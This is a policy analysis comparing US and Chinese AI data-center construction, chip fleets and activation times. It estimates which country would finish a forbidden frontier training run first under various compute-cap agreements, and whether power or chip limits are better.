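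Chinese state media describe two other large sites, but neither report allows a full comparison. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a *Global Times* article, reports that the Sugon 8000 system in Zhengzhou had been running for more than a month by late August 2026. The system has 100,000 Chinese AI chips, immersed in liquid for cooling, in a hall of only about 2,000 square meters. Li does not say when construction began or how fast the chips are.

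The other is Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the campus opened on August 6, 2026, and has a planned capacity of 2 GW. Epoch AI counts it as operational only from November 1, with 118 MW, about 6 percent of the planned capacity. So an official opening in China can come well before most of the machines are working.

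### Size, speed and the choice of sites

Developers building from the ground up took about the same time to begin operating a site in both countries, but they built much more at once in the United States. New Carlisle, in the United States, opened with 398 MW, while Horinger, in China, opened with 42 MW. From the first work on the site to the latest estimate, the American sites added an average of 32 MW a month at New Carlisle, 28 at Abilene and almost 60 at Colossus 2. In China, VNET's campus added 7 MW a month and Horinger 5. Every site that has held the record for computing power since August 2024 is in the United States, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months.

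The comparison makes American construction look somewhat faster than it is, because these are among the country's most successful projects. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the developer has a good chance of finishing it, so its database omits companies still waiting for a grid connection before they clear any land. Timing each project from land clearing also leaves out earlier waits for power and permits. The four American sites show what rich developers can do with gas turbines, an old substation or a well-chosen location, but a typical American developer may wait much longer.

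Even so, the results fit poorly with the claim that China's electricity lets it build AI data centers faster. Horinger took longer to open than any of the four American sites, although its region has a large surplus of wind and coal power. Either China was slow for a reason other than electricity, or Huawei had no need to hurry.

### Whether chips set the pace at Horinger

Building 4 is the best evidence that something other than electricity delayed Horinger. Its structure was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, and the paving and landscaping around it were mostly finished by June, but it was not running until May 2026. Building 1 opened on the same campus in June 2025, so Huawei could get power to at least part of the site.

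A shortage of chips would explain the delay. A building's cooling doesn't need to be finished before there are machines to cool, and other customers were waiting for the same Huawei chips. At the end of 2025, Horinger's one working AI building held perhaps 25,000 Ascend chips, about 2 percent of the 1.25 million that Huawei had made. If filling the campus had been a national priority, the government could have told Huawei to send more chips there.

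DeepSeek's plans suggest that chip supply still determines how quickly data centers can be built. The company wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia, but the timing depends on how many Huawei can produce, according to TechNode (2026). At the chip speed assumed for Building 6 at Horinger, those chips would equal about 78,000 H100e, nearly as much as the whole Horinger campus has now. DeepSeek plans to use the chips to run finished models, not to train them.

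Satellite images can't rule out other causes. The manufacturer may have delivered the cooling towers late, or the southern part of the campus, where Building 4 stands, may have had to wait for its own power connection. Demand may also have been weak, since several western clusters had mostly empty racks in early 2025. VNET's later buildings at Ulanqab are taking about two years, compared with roughly one for its first group, and no reason is recorded.

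Chip supply is the most likely explanation for Horinger, but nobody outside Huawei has shown it directly. The 20 months to first operation are a poor measure of how fast China could build in an emergency, because Huawei was building in stages for commercial use and had too few chips to fill everything immediately. None of the Chinese cases with known dates involves both chips already in storage and a government that wants the building as soon as possible.

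### Fitting chips into a finished hall

A state that already had an empty data hall with working power and cooling would avoid most of this construction. It would still have to bring in the racks, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and test them, a stage developers call fit-out. In its study of construction speeds, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, but much of that time is spent finishing the interior, which would already be done in such a hall.

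| Building | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 25,000 H100e running | 100,000 H100e running | 3 weeks |
| Abilene, Building 1 | First racks arrive | 127,000 H100e running | About 3 months |
| Abilene, Building 3 | Power and cooling equipment in place | Building running | About 4 months |
| Horinger, Building 1 | Structure complete | Building running | About 3.5 months |
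| New Carlisle, Building 11 | Roof complete | Building running | About 7 months |
| Horinger, Building 4 | Structure complete except for cooling towers | Building running | Over 14 months |

The first building at Abilene is the closest example of a measured fit-out. Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and Crusoe announced that the first phase was live on September 30. Some interior work was not due to finish until September, so the crews were working in an unfinished hall and might have been faster if everything had been ready on the first day.

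Colossus 1 sets a rough lower limit on the time needed. Its computing power grew by 75,000 H100e in 22 days, or about 3,400 a day. But these figures are based on when clusters came online, and technicians had probably installed many of the servers before August 11. The whole conversion, including the cooling and power, took more than four months.

Building 3 at Abilene took longer to open than its appearance suggested. In January 2026 all its power and cooling equipment seemed to be in place, and Epoch AI expected it to open within three months. On April 22 Oracle reported that only 200 MW was operational at the site, which accounts for no more than the first two buildings. The best estimate for Building 3's opening is now late May. A hall can look finished from above while technicians are still testing equipment or waiting for chips or the final power connection.

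The two longest cases in the table were unfinished halls. New Carlisle's Building 11 had a roof in May 2025, but workers were still installing generators nearby in September. Horinger's Building 4 lacked cooling towers.

Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for filling one large hall when the chips are available and the power and cooling already work. An experienced crew under great pressure might finish in several weeks, while problems could stretch the job to four months or more. The forecast that Building 2 at Horinger will open in December 2026 and the dates for VNET's buildings are also based on an assumed three months for fit-out, so they do not add to the evidence.

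Several halls can be filled as quickly as one if there are enough crews and the chips arrive together. At Abilene, the eight buildings opened over 13 months mainly because the builders finished them in stages. Moving chips from a working data center would add the time needed to remove, pack and transport them, which none of these cases includes.

The opening date can also come before the whole cluster is ready to train a model. According to Epoch AI, some companies call a site operational when it begins to draw power, and others when the first computing clusters come online. A single very large training run requires troubleshooting that may continue after either date.

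Chinese crews would also have more equipment to install for the same computing power. Building 1 at Abilene reached 127,000 H100e with about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Matching that computing power with the mix of Ascend chips at Horinger would take about 176,000 chips and many more optical links to connect them. A fit-out with Huawei's hardware could well take longer than Abilene's three months unless Huawei sent larger crews or did more of the assembly and testing at its factories.

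## Working out which country would finish a training run first

If a compute cap collapsed and the United States and China began the same forbidden training run on the same day, each country's breakout time would be its activation time plus its training time:

T = A + W ÷ R

A is activation time, W is the amount of computation in the run (in FLOP), and R is the combined speed of the chips taking part (in FLOP per second). Extra electricity can shorten A. It can also raise R while some chips are waiting for power, but not once all the chips are running.

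The calculations below are original and combine published estimates of chips, power and construction times. Those estimates are good enough to compare the two countries, but too rough to predict a date.

### The lead China would need

Suppose the American fleet is k times as fast as the Chinese one and needs D days for the run. The Chinese fleet then needs k × D days, and China finishes first only if:

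A(US) − A(China) > (k − 1) × D

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent, so k, the ratio between them, is about 7. In early 2026, the United States had roughly 14 million H100e and China roughly 2 million. A training run that took the whole American fleet 30 days would take the whole Chinese fleet 210, so China would have to start more than 180 days before the United States to finish first.

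A run of that length on 14 million H100e would be enormous. The table assumes that each H100e runs at half the H100's peak 8-bit speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | US training time | Chinese training time | Lead China needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 hours | 14 hours | 12 hours |
| 10^27 | 20 hours | 6 days | 5 days |
| 10^28 | 8 days | 58 days | 50 days |
| 3.6 × 10^28 | 30 days | 210 days | 180 days |

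Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that recent frontier training runs used about 10^26 FLOP. The American advantage in chips would let the US finish a run of that size half a day sooner than China. China could finish it in 12 days with a twentieth of its chips, so whichever country activated a modest cluster first would finish first. The total number of chips each country has would matter only for runs at least a hundred times larger.

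A state might need much more computing to produce a model than the final run uses. AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments and abandoned models, and the final run accounts for less than a quarter of the total at the three companies in Ostrovsky's comparison. If producing a 10^28 model took five times as much computing as the final run alone, China's required lead would rise from 50 days to 250. A state that already had a tested design could skip most of the extra computing.

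China could also gain its lead through secrecy. If it began training unnoticed, American activation time would include the time the United States took to detect the run and decide to respond. Six months of undetected training would give China the same lead as finishing construction six months earlier, and that lead would not depend on electricity.

### Matching China with part of the American fleet

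The United States would not have to power all of its chips before it started. With one seventh of them running, it would have the same speed as China's whole fleet. If it started later than China, it would need a larger share to finish at the same time:

share of US fleet needed = D ÷ (k × D − delay)

At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity for 20 million H100e, or 1.5 kW per H100e. At that rate, the American fleet needs about 21 GW. The next table applies the formula to the 30-day run.

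| US starts training later than China by | Share of US fleet needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14% | 3 GW |
| 60 days | 20% | 4 GW |
| 90 days | 25% | 5 GW |
| 120 days | 33% | 7 GW |
| 150 days | 50% | 10.5 GW |
| 180 days | 100% | 21 GW |

American data centers already have several times the 3 GW in the first row. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American, have 20.4 GW of capacity including cooling. Two of these sites, Colossus 2 and Abilene, together have 2.5 million H100e, more computing power than all of China had at the start of the year, and run on about 2.1 GW of IT power. With New Carlisle, the total is 3.3 million H100e, enough to match the roughly 3 million China may have by the end of 2026.

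China needs nearly twice as much electricity as the United States for the same computing power, and running all 2 million H100e would take about 5.5 GW. If both countries started with no electricity and connected it at the same rate, the United States would have almost twice as much computing power running at every stage. It would also have chips left to connect after China had run out.

### When a run is confined to one site

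Nobody has shown that a single run can use a whole country's chips. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try it. At the other extreme, one could assume that each country must train at its largest site.

Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e. VNET's campus at Ulanqab, the largest Chinese site in the database, has 123,000, so k rises to 12. A 30-day run at Colossus 2 would use about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The same run would take about a year at Ulanqab, so China would need a head start of 330 days to finish at the same time. The ratio hardly changes with three sites in each country, since Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle together have 13 times as much computing power as Ulanqab, Horinger and Huawei's campus at Wuhu.

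The estimates for Chinese sites could be far off. Cottier and Bye give Horinger a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the true figure could be 1.7 times their central estimate. If the figure for Ulanqab were too low by the same factor, k would still be about 7. A larger secret site would change the comparison more. The three Chinese sites hold only about an eighth of the country's early-2026 stock, and the location of much of the rest is unknown.

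To match Ulanqab with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the United States would need about 105 MW of IT power, or 135 MW including cooling. xAI built about that much at Colossus 1 in roughly four months. The government could also clear other work out of an existing site, since even the biggest sites serve several customers. For example, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor both use Colossus 2.

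The gap between sites may narrow. Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, and an August projection for Colossus 2 was 1,824,000 by early that year, which gives a k of less than 5. But if VNET kept using Ascend 910C chips, the expansion at Ulanqab would take about 350,000 more of them, most of the 430,000 that Huawei can make from its remaining foreign memory. Microsoft also plans a site in Wisconsin with 2,263 MW of IT power by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

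Limiting the number of chips in a run would help China much more than limiting the run to one site. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held. If that were the technical maximum, the United States couldn't use most of its chips for the run. It would train with 2.5 million H100e and China with 2 million, so k would be only 1.25. The largest run in the first table would take 168 days in the United States and 210 in China, so a lead of six weeks would be enough for China. This assumes China could combine all of its chips, which come from many manufacturers.

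### Four starting points

The value of electricity depends on the condition in which an agreement would leave the chips and data centers. The table uses the training run that takes the full American fleet 30 days. Times are in days, with activation time listed before training time.

| Condition under the agreement | United States | China | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed and powered | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 + 210 = 240 | US by 180 |
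| Chips stored, data centers intact | 150 + 30 = 180 | 120 + 210 = 330 | US by 150 |
| Data centers dismantled, US waits for the grid | 1,460 + 30 = 1,490 | 540 + 210 = 750 | China by 740 |
| Data centers dismantled, US connects chips in stages | 480 + 210 = 690 | 540 + 210 = 750 | US by 60 |
| Equal chip stocks, stored, data centers intact | 150 + 210 = 360 | 120 + 210 = 330 | China by 30 |

**Chips installed and powered.** If the chips go on serving users under the agreement, activation mostly means rewiring the network and finding faults. The table allows both countries a month for this. Unlimited free electricity would not help China finish sooner, because its chips already have all the power they can use. To finish first, China would have to begin training about six months before the United States, through secrecy or a very slow American response.

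**Chips stored away from intact data centers.** In the table, transporting the chips takes one month and installing them takes three. The United States needs another month, on the assumption that some utilities have promised the power to other customers. China's 30-day head start is far too short to make up for its slower training. China would finish first only if the American delay were more than five months longer than shown and nearly all the American chips had to wait. If a quarter of them, or 5 GW worth, could start on time, the United States would still finish first.

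Crews could matter more than electricity here, since Huawei's hardware takes more installation work than Nvidia's for the same computing power.

If both countries had to rebuild data centers that had been dismantled or disconnected, electricity could decide which finished a training run first. The first part of a Chinese AI data center typically takes 18 months to build on bare ground. If American developers waited the average four years for grid power and trained nothing until every chip was connected, China would finish two years ahead.

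No government in a hurry would wait like that. The fastest American builders have opened large sites from bare ground in 16 months, using gas turbines or existing substations. Suppose the United States started its first chips after 16 months and connected the rest at a steady rate over the next L days, adding them to the run as they came online. The number of active chips would rise in a straight line, so the work done would grow with the square of the time, and the run would take:

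training time = √(2 × L × D)

With L at two years and D at 30 days, the United States would finish training in 209 days, 60 days before China, with most of its fleet still unconnected. If connecting the whole fleet took four years, the United States would need 296 days and China would finish 26 days earlier. Stopping a run to add chips takes time, which would make both American results slightly worse.

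Both rebuilding schedules are far faster than anything either country has done. Connecting the American fleet in two years would take about 11 simultaneous projects at the pace of Colossus 2. To be ready in 18 months, China would need the equivalent of 33 campuses growing at Ulanqab's pace. However, a chip shortage may have slowed Ulanqab, and a state with 2 million H100e in storage would not face one. China could therefore finish first because of its ability to supply 5.5 GW to new sites quickly, but only if the United States took much longer to supply its first few gigawatts.

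If an agreement equalized chip stocks at 2 million H100e in each country, k would be 1 and the right-hand side of the break-even condition would be zero, so any lead in activation would be enough to finish first. A 30-day lead, which left China 150 days behind with unequal stocks, would put it 30 days ahead. If the agreement also required both countries to dismantle their data centers, China's full advantage in construction and grid connections would count toward its lead.

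Even then, the United States would have to power only 3 GW of chips instead of 21, which it could do at a few well-chosen sites. Equal stocks of chips would not give China a lead if both countries kept them installed and powered.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The break-even condition can also be written without k:

A(US) − A(China) > W ÷ R(China) − W ÷ R(US)

The lead China needs depends mostly on its training time. When k is 7, China has to activate earlier by six-sevenths of that time. Adding American chips can raise the required lead only slightly, but adding Chinese chips can reduce it a great deal. The table holds the American fleet at 14 million H100e.

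| k | Assumption about China | Lead for 10^28 FLOP | Lead for 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 3 million more H200s | 15 days | 54 days |
| 4.7 | 1 million more H200s | 31 days | 110 days |
| 7 | 2 million H100e, all usable | 50 days | 180 days |
| 10 | Chinese-made chips run at a third of their rated speed | 75 days | 270 days |
| 12.5 | Only foreign chips are usable | 96 days | 345 days |

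*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 large systems, gives a k of 5, because the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in its sample and China had 15 percent. Smuggling adds a lot of uncertainty to any such ratio. If China has 3 million H100e instead of 2 million, k falls to 4.7, and if it has 1.5 million, k rises above 9.

American chip sales to China could change k within a year. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 export rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. Selling China the 3 million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations considered would have cut the lead China needs for the largest run from six months to less than two. Both figures assume the sales would not reduce the number of chips going to American buyers.

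**Software and reliability.** Rated speeds overstate how well Chinese chips train models compared with Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as an Ascend 910C, although its rated speed is only about 3.3 times as high. Relative to the GB300, the Ascend chip therefore does only 33 to 41 percent of the work its rating implies. The estimate allows for slow communication and failures. Cunningham assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress 40 to 75 percent of the time.

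The best evidence that Chinese chips can finish a large run is LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips and never had to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds the account plausible and estimates that the run took 33 days and about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in a recent frontier run. Meituan did not publish the actual duration or the failure rate. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

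Larger runs would take much longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips could train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s might need five days. A serious fault could also force the developers to discard weeks of work. If a 210-day run failed halfway and had to start over, it would lose 105 days, more than China could gain from any plausible improvement in the power supply to an intact data center.

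China's chips also don't work well together. According to Cunningham, processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other companies use different software, networks and number formats, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makes. China could keep its largest uniform group of chips for the main run and use the rest for experiments. Using only foreign chips would give it about 1.1 million H100e, but even these mix the slow H20 with much faster models.

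**Growth to 2030.** Without a compute cap, k will probably rise. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei to ship 880,000. If 72 percent of Nvidia's chips went to the United States, the American fleet would grow to about 31 million by the end of the year, and k would be about 10. A higher k does not always make China's task harder, because larger fleets shorten the run in both countries. The 3.6 × 10^28 run would take the United States 14 days and China 140, so China would need a lead of 126 days instead of 180.

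Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million H100e a year by 2028. Three years at that rate would put more than 200 million in the United States by the end of 2030, without counting other manufacturers. China would have 6 million if Huawei's output leveled off and 23 million in the most optimistic projection, so k would be at least 9.

A cap that stopped growth only in the United States would have the opposite effect. If the American fleet stayed at 14 million while China's secretly grew to 6.4 million, k would be 2.2 and the lead for the largest run would shrink to 36 days. If China's fleet reached 23 million, it would be the faster one, and China could start almost two weeks late and still finish first. Chip production on that scale would be very difficult to hide, and so would the data centers. TechNode reports that DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia is eventually meant to use power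 on a gigawatt scale. A gigawatt of Ascend chips is about 370,000 H100e, or five months of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. Tom's Hardware concludes that China can construct a gigawatt data center building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

### Pooling a country's chips

National totals may overstate the American advantage, since no single American project has 14 million H100e. Beijing could order companies to give their chips to one project while American companies kept competing. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China pools two-thirds of its chips, or 10 percent of the world's computing power, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. That would make k only 1.5 to 2.

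Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI companies, which gives this objection some support. But the share used by OpenAI and Anthropic is growing quickly.

American chips are also less scattered than the objection implies. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, or two and a half times China's total. The table compares several degrees of pooling for the 3.6 × 10^28 run.

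| Fleet | H100e | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole American fleet | 14 million | 30 days |
| Google | 5 million | 84 days |
| Project with 15 percent of the world total | 3 million | 140 days |
| All of China | 2 million | 210 days |
| Two-thirds of China's chips | 1.3 million | 315 days |

China would need a 126-day lead over Google even if it pooled all its chips, and a 231-day lead if it pooled two-thirds of them. Google's advantage would be smaller if it could use only its chips in the United States, since some are in other countries. But Google designs most of its AI chips itself, so its fleet is more uniform than any China could assemble.

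Pooling would be slow in China too, which would add to its activation time. The government would have to find the smuggled chips, about a third of the stock, and bring compatible chips together, then persuade or force companies to give up computing that their customers depend on.

The objection is more convincing for ordinary competition than for breakout. An American government that had decided on a forbidden run could also take over private data centers, and it would need only one very large owner to cooperate in order to match China. If lawsuits or political opposition kept it from acting at all, the comparison would be between China and whichever American company was willing to break the law.

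### Limits on power and limits on chips

Negotiators could limit either the electricity AI data centers use or the number of chips they run. An equal limit on power would favor the United States, because its data centers get much more computing from each gigawatt.

| Site | Country | H100e per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | United States | 1.40 million |
| Abilene | United States | 1.24 million |
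| Colossus 2 | United States | 1.18 million |
| New Carlisle | United States | 0.79 million |
| Ulanqab (VNET) | China | 0.56 million |
| Horinger | China | 0.48 million |
| Zhangbei | China | 0.19 million |

Epoch AI's October update gives the figure for Lake Mariner, which runs Google's newest chips for Anthropic. Zhangbei performs so poorly because its Nvidia H20 chips are slow.

The next table shows how several limits would affect the early-2026 fleets. It assumes that a country short of power would run its most efficient chips first, except in the 10 GW row, which uses the American fleet's average efficiency.

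| Limit in each country | Active US fleet (H100e) | Active Chinese fleet (H100e) | Lead China needs for 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 million | 2 million | 180 days |
| 10 GW | 6.7 million | 2 million | 147 days |
| 3 GW | 2.7 million | 1.4 million | 144 days |
| 2 million H100e | 2 million | 2 million | 0 days |

A limit of 10 GW would halve the American chip fleet and leave China's unaffected, since China's chips can use only about 5.5 GW. A limit of 3 GW would restrict both countries, but the United States would still have almost twice as much computing power. China would do better under an equal limit on chips, because it could use as much electricity as it needed and would only have to spend more on fuel and cooling equipment to make up for its inefficient hardware.

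A fixed power limit would also weaken over time. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year, so 10 GW would support nearly twice as much computing after two years. Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind, so the United States would benefit first. The agreement would have to lower the limit regularly or ban new chip models.

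How quickly each country could exceed a limit also matters. A government that can restore a gigawatt in weeks gives up little by disconnecting it. China's idle coal plants and state-run grid would make power easier to restore wherever substations and data halls were still in place, so removing the transformers would constrain China more than ordering them switched off. Disconnection could take longer to undo in the United States, where a disconnected site might lose its grid capacity to another customer.

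Inspectors can estimate a data center's power capacity from its cooling equipment, but they can learn little from its electricity use about what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably use power measurements to distinguish training from other work if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive them. They prefer to track the chips themselves, through inspections or devices that report a chip's location, partly because a state could spread training across many small sites. This is a good reason to rely mainly on chip limits and use power limits as a backup.

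An agreement based on chips would still have to account for how quickly each country could activate them. If each country had 2 million H100e in storage and China could activate its chips 30 days sooner, the United States would need 2.33 million H100e, or 17 percent more than China, to finish the 3.6 × 10^28 run at the same time. If China could activate its chips 90 days sooner, the United States would need 3.5 million.

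Extra chips are less effective at offsetting a late start in smaller runs. The United States would need about twice as many chips as China to offset the same 30-day lead in a 10^28 run. In a 10^27 run, no number of extra chips would help, because China would finish training in six days, before the United States had activated anything. To prevent runs of that size, an agreement would have to equalize activation times directly, for example by requiring both countries to remove the same equipment from their data centers and keep their chips equally far away.
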